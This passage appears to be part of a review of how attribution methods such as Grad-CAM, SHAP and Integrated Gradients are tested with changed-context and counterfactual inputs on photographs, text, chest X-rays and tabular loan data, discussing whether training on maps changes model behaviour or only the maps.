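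Heat on the distractors counts twice, because if a share q of the map falls there, the same share is missing from the keyboard's cell, and the sum is at least 2q. But the scaling removes all information about strength, so the penalty would be zero if the evidence for "keyboard" were half as strong in the grid and the heat had the same pattern.

For AlexNet, an older network, Pillai and Pirsiavash used a version of Grad-CAM that keeps a separate gradient for each position, as HiResCAM does. This avoids the averaging that made Grad-CAM highlight the wrong dog in grids with disconnected cells.

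They evaluated the maps with four measures. The Pointing Game counts how often the map's highest point lands on the object, with a margin of 15 pixels. The Stochastic Pointing Game treats the map as a probability distribution, draws 100 points from it and counts the hits. Content Heatmap is the object share. Negative Quadrants Heatmap is the share of a grid's map that falls on the distractors, so lower is better. These are the ImageNet results in per cent:

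| Network | Training | Accuracy | Pointing Game | Stochastic Pointing Game | Object share | Share on distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 56.5 | 72.8 | 53.5 | 45.8 | 43.5 |
| AlexNet | Consistency | 56.2 | 73.7 | 61.2 | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 69.4 | 79.8 | 60.5 | 54.4 | 24.4 |
| ResNet18 | Consistency | 67.7 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 57.7 | 7.6 |
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 76.1 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 21.5 |
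| ResNet50 | Consistency | 74.4 | 80.3 | 65.3 | 59.4 | 7.4 |

On the two ResNets, training reduced the distractors' share, which the loss penalised, by about two thirds, but also lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The object share in ordinary photographs, which the loss did not penalise directly, rose by only 2 to 5 points.

Changing the architecture raised ResNet18's object share more than consistency training did. Pillai and Pirsiavash replaced the ResNets' final averaging step with one that keeps only each feature's highest value. With ordinary training, this raised ResNet18's object share to 62.9%, but it also raised the distractors' share to 39.0%. Taken alone, the first increase would suggest that the network relied less on context, and the second that it relied more. For ResNet50, the same change barely affected the object share, at 54.2%, and raised the distractors' share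 to 33.9%.

### If Grad-CAM is wrong, what has the network learned?

The grid doesn't directly address the problem of the fish and the hand. The target is the network's own map of the original photograph, so if that map has heat on the hand, the training penalizes a grid map that leaves the hand out. The distractors are random photographs from other classes, which have no particular association with fish. The training therefore discourages heat on unrelated pictures nearby, but the association that worried Pillai and Pirsiavash is between the fish and the hand in the same photograph.

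A network can also satisfy the loss without ignoring the distractors. In a standard ResNet, the class score is an average of contributions from the cells of the last feature grid, apart from a constant. Grad-CAM shows these contributions in proportion but sets the negative ones to zero. Here are three invented networks, with each photograph treated as one cell:

| Network | Keyboard's contribution | Distractors' total contribution | Class score | Heat on distractors |
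|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors raise the score | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Distractors have no effect | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Distractors lower the score | 6 | −4 | 0.5 | 0% |

The last two networks both have a penalty of zero, but the distractors change the score by 1 point in the third network, as they do in the first.

Wang and Lu found that a background's influence spreads to other positions in the deeper layers, where Grad-CAM operates. A network could therefore reduce the heat on a lawn by moving the lawn's evidence into the cells over the dog. Conversely, Grad-CAM may highlight something the network doesn't use, in which case training will alter a network that had nothing wrong with it.

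These examples show what the loss permits, but real networks may not behave this way. To find out, Pillai and Pirsiavash computed maps with two methods they had not used in training, FullGrad and contrastive excitation backpropagation. The latter traces the output back through positive connections only. The test used a ResNet18 and MS-COCO, a collection of photographs that often contain several kinds of object.

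The Pointing Game score rose from 59.9% to 64.9% with FullGrad and from 63.3% to 65.6% with excitation backpropagation. But the distractors' share only went from 73.8% to 73.5% with FullGrad and stayed at 74.9% with excitation backpropagation. A flat map would give distractors 75%, because they fill three of the four cells. Neither method could separate the keyboard's cell from the rest, before or after training.

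On MS-COCO, consistency training lowered the distractors' share under Grad-CAM itself only from 29.3% to 28.4%, so there was also little improvement to transfer to other methods. Pillai and Pirsiavash did not check the large reduction on ImageNet with other methods. Their results support a modest transfer in where the highest point falls, but not in the property they trained for.

### Matching maps after a crop or a flip

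The follow-up, Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, replaced the grids with ordinary image transformations. If the software crops, enlarges or flips a photograph, the map should change in the same way. The method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), also requires each photograph's map to differ from the maps of other photographs. For one photograph in a batch, the added loss is

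L = −log [exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)]

Here s₊ is the cosine similarity between the transformed map of the original photograph and the map of the transformed photograph. The sum runs over the maps of all transformed photographs in the batch, including the matching one, and τ is a constant set to 0.5.

The comparison with other photographs prevents the network from getting a low loss by producing the same map for every photograph. In a batch of 32, doing so gives a loss of log 32 = 3.47. The lowest possible loss, 1.65, occurs when the matching maps are identical and the others don't overlap. On unseen ImageNet photographs, CGC lowered a ResNet50's loss from 3.15 to 2.64.

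Pillai and colleagues state their assumption openly: the argument for CGC supposes that Grad-CAM is truthful. Their ResNet50 results, in per cent, give reasons to question how much the training changed besides Grad-CAM's maps:

| Measure | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.60 |
| Object share under Grad-CAM | 54.77 | 71.75 |
| Object share under excitation backpropagation | 74.78 | 75.50 |
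| Accuracy on objects in unusual settings | 40.66 | 38.25 |
| Object share in unusual settings, under Grad-CAM | 51.66 | 74.20 |

The object share rose by 17 points under the method used in training and by 0.7 points under the other one. The second method started from a higher value but could still have risen by 25 points. The unusual settings come from UnRel, a dataset of scenes such as a person riding a giraffe. If CGC had made the network rely less on context, the network's accuracy should have held up better on UnRel than on ImageNet. Instead, it fell by 2.4 points on UnRel and 1.5 on ImageNet, while the maps improved greatly.

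Without the comparison to other photographs, the network's accuracy was 74.80% and its object share only 39.84%. Training can thus change the maps enough to shift the object share by 32 points while accuracy stays almost the same, although similar accuracy doesn't prove that the two networks relied on the same evidence.

CGC improved accuracy on some tasks with very similar classes or few training pictures. Accuracy at identifying types of aircraft rose from 83.7% to 85.7%, and accuracy at identifying bird species from five training pictures each rose from 51.7% to 55.2%. The training therefore changed the networks' predictions, but it is uncertain whether the change was the one that the maps appear to show.

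In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained vision transformers with the grid method and with CGC, using a gradient-based map designed for transformers. They then tested the networks with LIMA, which runs the model repeatedly to find a small set of regions that supports the prediction. For the smaller transformer, neither method made these regions more consistent under a flip. The overlap between the regions before and after the flip scored 0.14 with ordinary training, 0.14 with the grid method and 0.13 with CGC. Yet both methods made the networks more robust in the experiments on the full ImageNet, raising accuracy on ObjectNet, a dataset of objects in varied poses and settings, from 36.6% to about 39%.

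Jiao and colleagues propose training on LIMA's regions instead, which raised the flip score to 0.27. But they measured that score with LIMA and with the same kind of flip that they describe for training. The object share rose by 13 points when measured with LIMA and by 1 point with the gradient-based method. On a larger transformer, the gains were 11 and 6 points. Training with a better attribution method may help, but evaluating the result with that same method isn't an independent test.

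*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) applied CGC to brain scans from 233 patients with three types of tumour. The share of Grad-CAM's heat on the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Restoring the highest-scoring pixels first recovered the prediction faster than before, which suggests a more faithful map, but removing them first lowered the prediction more slowly, which suggests a less faithful one. A third measure, which removes whole regions, was 0.57 both with and without CGC. Akter and colleagues conclude that the maps agreed better with the tumours but were not consistently more faithful.

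### Does the behaviour change, or only the map?

Researchers had already found that one can occur without the other. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays. In the training data, the direction from which the X-ray was taken was correlated with the disease, and in the test data the correlation was reversed. An ordinary network's test AUROC was 0.20, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

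One remedy was to train the network to produce the same internal values when the pixels outside the diseased region were scrambled. This raised the AUROC to 0.68, but the overlap between the Integrated Gradients map and the diseased region fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Another was to penalise gradients outside the region. This raised the overlap for plain-gradient maps from 0.10 to 0.17, but the AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

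Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied this split systematically. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and added a clue to the class: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The clue matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. In one test set the clue was random, so a network that relied on it would do worse there.

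They trained a ResNet18 and a vision transformer with four additional objectives, each of which uses a mask of the clothing:

| Objective | What it adds to the loss | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The classification error on the clothing against a plain background | The picture |
| Uncertainty | A penalty for confident predictions when a disc hides the clothing | The picture |
| Invariance | The share of the map outside the clothing | The map |
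| Alignment | 1 minus the cosine similarity between the map and the mask | The map |

The maps used in training were plain gradients. To measure reliance directly, Dembinsky and colleagues showed the networks the clothing alone and the clue alone, then subtracted the accuracy on the clue from the accuracy on the clothing. They also computed the object share under six attribution methods. They tested faithfulness by altering pixels in order of their scores, from the highest down and from the lowest up. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change early when the highest-scoring pixels are altered first and late when the lowest-scoring pixels are.

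Acting on the picture was the better way to change the networks' behaviour. Sufficiency gave the clearest gains, improving accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and making the networks rely less on the clue and more on the clothing. The gains were largest for the coloured square and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. Sufficiency worked less well against the colour cast, which also tints the clothing and so remains when the background is removed.

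Invariance and Alignment, which act on the map, raised the object share by up to 14 points on average but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The gain in object share was clearest for the plain gradient and closely related methods, and weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Similarly, CGC's gain was large under Grad-CAM and small under excitation backpropagation.

Neither kind of improvement guaranteed a more faithful map. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance on the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six methods. When the researchers combined the four objectives against the coloured square, accuracy, reliance and object share all improved, but faithfulness fell again. They suggest that training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour. The original map, which highlighted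 the square, may have reflected the original model more accurately than the new map reflected the improved one.

The study doesn't test CGC or the grid method, which compare one map with another. Its objectives push maps towards a mask, and its images are small and artificial. Its results are still evidence against assuming that a better map means the model behaves better.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Where Not to Learn*. They penalised a network when the regions supporting its prediction lay outside the object, and checked the result with attribution methods they had not used in training. The attribution maps agreed better with the object in five of six comparisons. For a ResNet-101, the Grad-CAM score rose from 38% to 49%.

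Chen and colleagues also trained control networks with no map in the loss, using the same object masks to remove or replace backgrounds. Averaged over six combinations of network and dataset, accuracy was 68.6% with their method and 67.6% with the better control, so the map contributed something on average. But on one dataset, the ResNet-101's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 55.9% with their method and to 56.3% with background removal alone, so the masks could produce an improvement that they might have credited to the map without the control.

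### What a trained network can be said to have learned

Training a network with CGC changes its features so that its Grad-CAM maps follow crops and flips more closely, even on photographs it has not seen. The network may also rely more on the object, but Grad-CAM can't establish this, because the training rewarded consistent maps whether or not that reliance changed.

A consistency score is useful only if networks that ignore context pass more often than networks that rely on it. Suppose half of all networks ignore context, and 80% of these pass the test, compared with 20% of the others. A pass then raises the chance that a network ignores context from 50% to 80%. If training raises the pass rate to 95% for both kinds, the chance after a pass is still 50%, so the score no longer helps tell them apart. Dembinsky and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a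 measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A second attribution method is a useful check only if training has not affected it in the same way, which is doubtful for methods that use the same gradients. Replacing the background and recording the output gives better evidence. The developer should compare the network trained with the map penalty to a control trained on the same pictures and labels without it. If a dog's score falls by 0.3 in both networks when a beach replaces the lawn, the penalty has not reduced reliance on the lawn, even if the penalized network's two heatmaps look similar.

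## The same test on text, medical scans and tables

A consistency test can use any input that lets the tester keep one part fixed and change the rest. In text, the target object is a word or phrase and the context is the rest of the passage. In a medical scan, the object is the region that shows a disease and the context is everything around it. In a table where each row describes a case, such as a loan application, the object is one or more of the values in a row and the context is the rest of that row.

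The test assumes that the object, the output and the model's reliance on the object all stay the same when the context changes. How well these assumptions hold depends on the type of data. In text, a phrase can change meaning when the words around it change. In medical scans, a disease may be visible only by comparison with healthy tissue. Tests on tables often change the output on purpose.

### A fixed phrase can change its meaning

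A dog is still a dog on a beach, but the sentiment a word conveys can change with the sentence around it. "Funny" is praise in "the film is funny" and part of a complaint in "the film is never funny". A good sentiment classifier should treat the word differently in the two sentences, so a test that required equal attribution scores would penalise a faithful map.

In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) studied models that answer questions about a passage. Reordering the paragraphs often changed a model's answer. The researchers suspect the model had learned that answers tend to come early, a reliance on position that scores for individual words can't show.

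They therefore tested whether the scores for one text could predict how the model would respond to altered versions of it, rather than whether a word's score stayed the same.

### Predicting the answers of a question-answering model

In one example, the model had to compare two films that the passage described as documentaries, and it correctly answered "yes". Integrated Gradients gave high scores to both occurrences of "documentary", which suggests that the model had compared them. Ye and colleagues replaced one or both with "romance", which should have changed the answer, but the model still answered "yes" every time.

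In this test, the question stays fixed while facts in the passage change. For each of 50 yes/no questions, Ye and colleagues added up the scores of the words they were going to replace. If the total was above a threshold, they predicted that at least one replacement would change the answer. They then ran the model on the altered passages to check the prediction.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | AUROC |
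|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the more common outcome | 52% | – |
| The model's confidence | 64% | 0.498 |
| LIME | 72% | 0.736 |
| SHAP | 72% | 0.705 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72% | 0.752 |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | 84% | 0.879 |

Every method's accuracy is inflated, because Ye and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best result on these same 50 questions. The model's confidence has an AUROC no better than guessing, but choosing the best threshold still gives it an accuracy of 64%. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were right on only four more questions than the model's confidence was.

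Ye and colleagues designed the best method, which scores pairs of words using the attention weights that link them. It raises the weights in one layer from zero to their actual values and collects gradients along the way, as Integrated Gradients does with an input. Scoring pairs makes sense for questions that require comparing two facts. On two other kinds of question, the method beat the best single-word method by only about 2 percentage points.

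One of those kinds of question needs two steps of reasoning, such as identifying a woman and then finding which government position she held. In one case the model correctly answered that she had been an ambassador. Ye and colleagues left the passage intact but added a sentence about Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, and the model gave that position instead. A faithful map of the new answer should reflect that the model no longer chose the phrase about the ambassador.

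### Why deleting words misleads

Deleting words is the easiest way to change a text, but, as with altering pixels, the output may change only because the edited text no longer looks like normal input.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this problem arises. They used Gemma-2b, a small language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They counted an edited sentence as out of distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. These are the results for a general-purpose version of the model that follows instructions. The ranges cover three attribution methods for choosing the words to replace:

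| Treatment of the chosen words | Edited sentences out of distribution |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 20–81% |
| Replaced by a marker for an unknown word | 97–100% |
| Replaced by a marker for a masked word | 93–99% |
| Left in place but hidden from the model's attention | 63–81% |
| Rewritten by another language model | 1–11% |

For a version fine-tuned on the reviews, the figure never exceeded 2.3%, even after deletions. The sentences may still read unnaturally. Fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to style, so its own probabilities become a poor way to detect broken text.

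Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used the rewriting model to build a different test. They mask the 10% of words with the highest attribution scores, and the rewriting model fills the gaps with words that suit the opposite label. If the classifier's answer doesn't change, they mask 20%, and so on up to 50%. The fewer words they have to mask to change the answer, the more faithful they consider the attribution method.

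With one rewriting model and the fine-tuned classifier, a method based on the size of the gradient needed 33.5% of the words on average, compared with 44.6% for words chosen at random. With the general-purpose classifier, the figures were 41.4% and 44.8%. When that classifier sorted news articles by topic, no method consistently beat random choice.

Integrated Gradients did about as well as random choice on the film reviews, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed it with only five steps, far fewer than its designers recommend. Its poor result may be partly due to this rough calculation. They also warn that the rewriting model may exploit a shortcut in the classifier. A single well-chosen word could then flip the label, whatever role the original words played.

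### Comparing explanations with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, show how much the choice of edit can affect a verdict on an attribution method. Their test keeps the 20% of words or word fragments with the highest scores and changes everything else, so the kept words are the target object. It then measures how much of the prediction survives:

retention = [s(kept) − s(empty)] / [s(full) − s(empty)]

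where s is the model's score for its original answer. For "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the full text scores 0.78 for "positive", an empty text 0.50, and "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone 0.72. The retention is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79.

The test repeats the calculation for 50 random selections with the same number of words. The win rate is the share of these selections that the explanation beats, which in this example is 46 of 50, or 92%. The random selections go through the same edits, so damage from the editing affects both sides of the comparison.

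Basu and Chakraborty then replace the other words with text from elsewhere in the dataset instead of deleting them, after filtering out words that give away the label. The win rate for the same two words falls to 44%. Across seven language models, the two kinds of edit sometimes agreed and sometimes did not:

| Model and task | Attribution method | Win rate, other words deleted | Win rate, other words replaced |
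|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, same task | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, same task | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

On the first task, attention weights appear to explain Llama 3.2 slightly better than gradients do when words are deleted, but much worse when words are replaced. Neither edit is the correct one, because deletion leaves fragments and the replacement text can add evidence of its own. For example, if "gorgeous" now stands beside "slow" and "familiar", a lower score for "positive" may be reasonable because the sentence is less enthusiastic. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the difference between them as a measure of uncertainty.

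With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call such explanations anti-faithful because they do worse than random words, but that is too strong for most of them. Sixteen of the 18 win rates were between 39.5% and 50%, and the test counts a tie as a loss, so many of these explanations may just be uninformative. The clearest failure was GPT-2 with gradients on the sentence-pair task, which had a win rate of 29.5%.

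### Counterfactual prompts for chatbots

A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester has to compare how often an answer occurs, not just check whether it occurs once. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a second language model looks for unexpected behaviour in them. To find out what causes the behaviour, that model then edits the prompt 10 to 15 times and collects 30 new responses after each edit.

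In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake occurred in 1 of 30 responses. The original names had misled the model, although they don't affect what the code does.

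Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that an edit would change a behaviour. They labelled a claim true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. With 30 responses per prompt, chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of up to 13 points. A change of 50 points is therefore very unlikely to be noise, but an edit could have a small real effect even when the claim about it was labelled false.

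They used 1,294 of these claims to test three tools that interpret a model's internal values. One answers questions about the values, another describes them in words, and the third breaks them into labelled features. A separate language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Its AUROC was 0.814 without any tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the tool that describes the values in words.

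In one misleading case, Gemma filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", that the user never mentioned. It copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

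None of these tools produces an attribution map, so the result doesn't show that heatmaps over text would fail too. But the design would suit such heatmaps, and the comparison without a tool is worth copying. Without that comparison, an AUROC of 0.81 would look like a success for any explanation, even though a reader could reach it from the conversation alone.

### Editing a chest X-ray

Surroundings matter more for identifying a disease on a scan than for identifying a dog in a photograph. Doctors often compare the width of the heart with that of the chest to judge whether the heart is enlarged, so the same heart can look normal in one chest and too large in another.

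Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, edited both the finding and its surroundings to check what a model had used. They tested models that answer written questions about pictures. Each question asked whether the scan showed a particular finding, such as an enlarged heart, that experts had already marked with a box. Xiong and colleagues kept a question only if it passed three checks:

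1. The model answers it correctly.
2. The answer changes when RadEdit, an image generator for X-rays, removes the finding from the box.
3. The answer stays the same when RadEdit edits everything outside the box. They made two such edits, one to remove the same finding and one to remove any abnormality.

The second check shows whether the model responds to the finding at all. The third uses changed-context pairs, with the finding as the target object. Together they provide direct evidence about the model, which Elangovan and Ting lacked when they compared X-ray maps from two stages of training.

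Six models each answered 6,170 questions. When they answered without writing out their reasoning, only 1,880 of the 37,020 combinations of model and question (5%) passed all three checks. On one dataset, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% passed. This doesn't prove that it relied on the wrong part of the scan, because every question concerned a finding that was present, so a model that always answered "yes" would pass the first check every time but never the second. RadEdit may also have left traces of some findings behind.

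Xiong and colleagues then converted the maps from 11 attribution methods into boxes and compared them with the experts' boxes. These are some of the average overlaps (IoU) on the three datasets, in per cent:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
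| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention had the highest overlap of the 11 methods on two of the datasets, but its boxes contained at least 99.9% of the marked area on average, apparently because they covered almost the whole scan. A tester could have matched or beaten the other ten methods on those datasets by highlighting nearly everything.

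Some of the low scores come from the conversion to boxes, which kept only the top 10% of each map's non-zero values. When Xiong and colleagues tuned this threshold for each method, the average overlap for Integrated Gradients rose from 13.2% to 26.4%. That is still only about the level of gradient-weighted attention, which highlights almost everything and averages 26.3% on the same questions.

MedFocus, the last method in the table, is the paper's own method. It divides the scan into anatomical regions such as the heart and the left lung, blacks out the box around each one, and picks the region or pair of regions whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. The benchmark suits this approach because it selects questions for which removing a region changes the answer. MedFocus also takes its list of regions from ImaGenome, the dataset on which it has its largest lead. On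 VinDR-CXR, where the marked areas are much smaller, it is only about 1 point ahead of occlusion.

A low overlap doesn't always mean the map is wrong, either. On ImaGenome, 60% of the area that occlusion highlighted was inside the experts' boxes, but the highlighted area covered only 37% of the boxes. A faithful map may mark only the edge of an enlarged heart, just as it may mark only the corners of a square. Xiong and colleagues point out that their checks show the boxed region was necessary for the answer, but that the model may have used other evidence too. So a map with some heat outside the box could be correct, even for a question that passed all three checks.

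### When a nearby case gets a different decision

In a table, a tester can change one column and keep the others the same. Many tests on tables use counterfactuals, which are cases close to the original that receive a different decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) gives the example of Mr Smith, who would have received a loan if he had earned 10,000 euros more.

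Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, use such pairs to measure how much SHAP values shift. For each case, the program DiCE generates plausible counterfactuals. DiCE is designed to produce a varied set, and its results can depend on the random seed, so they run it with several seeds, remove duplicates and keep the nearest counterfactuals. Then they compute how far each feature's SHAP value moves between the original and its counterfactuals. They apply the procedure to four datasets from fairness research, using logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of decision tree, and compare stability between groups of people.

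Käsbohrer and colleagues describe large shifts in SHAP values after small, realistic changes as fragility. But SHAP values should shift between a case and its counterfactual, because completeness ties their total to the model's output. Käsbohrer and colleagues use the same background data as the baseline for both cases and explain the raw score, whose sign decides the outcome. If that score rises from −1 to 1, the SHAP values must rise by 2 in total, so a method whose values all stayed the same would be wrong.

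A feature's attribution can also correctly change when the feature itself does not, as the object's did in the model that multiplied its inputs. Suppose a bank's model outputs 1, for approval, only if an applicant has both a steady job and a high enough income, and outputs 0 otherwise. Mr Smith has the job but not the income. If the baseline is an applicant who has neither, his job has a Shapley value of 0. If he earned 10,000 euros more, he would get the loan, and his job and income would each have a value of ½. The job's value rises because the job helps him only if his income is high enough.

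Logistic regression is a useful check because its raw score is a weighted sum of the features. If the explanations share a background and replace features independently, a column that keeps its value must keep its attribution, and any change is a calculation error. Trees and neural networks can combine features, as the bank's model does, so an unchanged column may correctly get a different attribution.

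Sampling can also change the values. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), repeated explanations of the same prediction often disagreed, even when the model was highly confident. Sampled versions of SHAP therefore need repeated runs on an unchanged input, as LIME does. The background also has to stay fixed, because it determines what the input is compared with. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Dervovic and colleagues, 2021) changes that comparison by building the background from counterfactuals. For example, Mr Smith's income may count in his favour when he is compared with all applicants, but count against him when he is compared only with those who received a loan.

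Counterfactuals can also test attributions without comparing two sets of scores. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses them to measure whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highly are necessary or sufficient for a decision. To test sufficiency, for example, one can hold Mr Smith's low income fixed and let DiCE change everything else. If DiCE finds many versions of him who get the loan, his low income was not enough to cause the refusal, even if it has a high attribution score.

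### How well each setting keeps the object fixed

| Setting | What the tester can keep identical | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | The object's pixels, size and position | How well its edges and lighting fit the scene |
| Text | The words of a phrase | Their meaning and their position in the text |
| Medical scans | The pixels inside the marked box | How the finding compares with the rest of the body |
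| Tables | The values in chosen columns | How those values combine with the others, and whether such a case could exist |

Tables allow the most exact control, since a number can be copied without the mismatched edges or lighting that can reveal an edited image. But a model can reasonably treat an income of 40,000 euros differently for a single person and a parent of four, because it means something different for each. Text gives the weakest guarantee that the fixed phrase will keep contributing the same thing, because one added word such as "never" can reverse its contribution.

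Medical scans are the most similar to photographs, but the experts' box marks a finding less reliably than an outline marks a dog in a photograph. The box may include healthy tissue and leave out signs of the same disease elsewhere. It is therefore reasonable to expect equal scores only if a doctor could recognise the finding from the boxed region alone, as with a small, well-defined nodule, and the model's answer and probability both stay the same when the rest of the scan changes.
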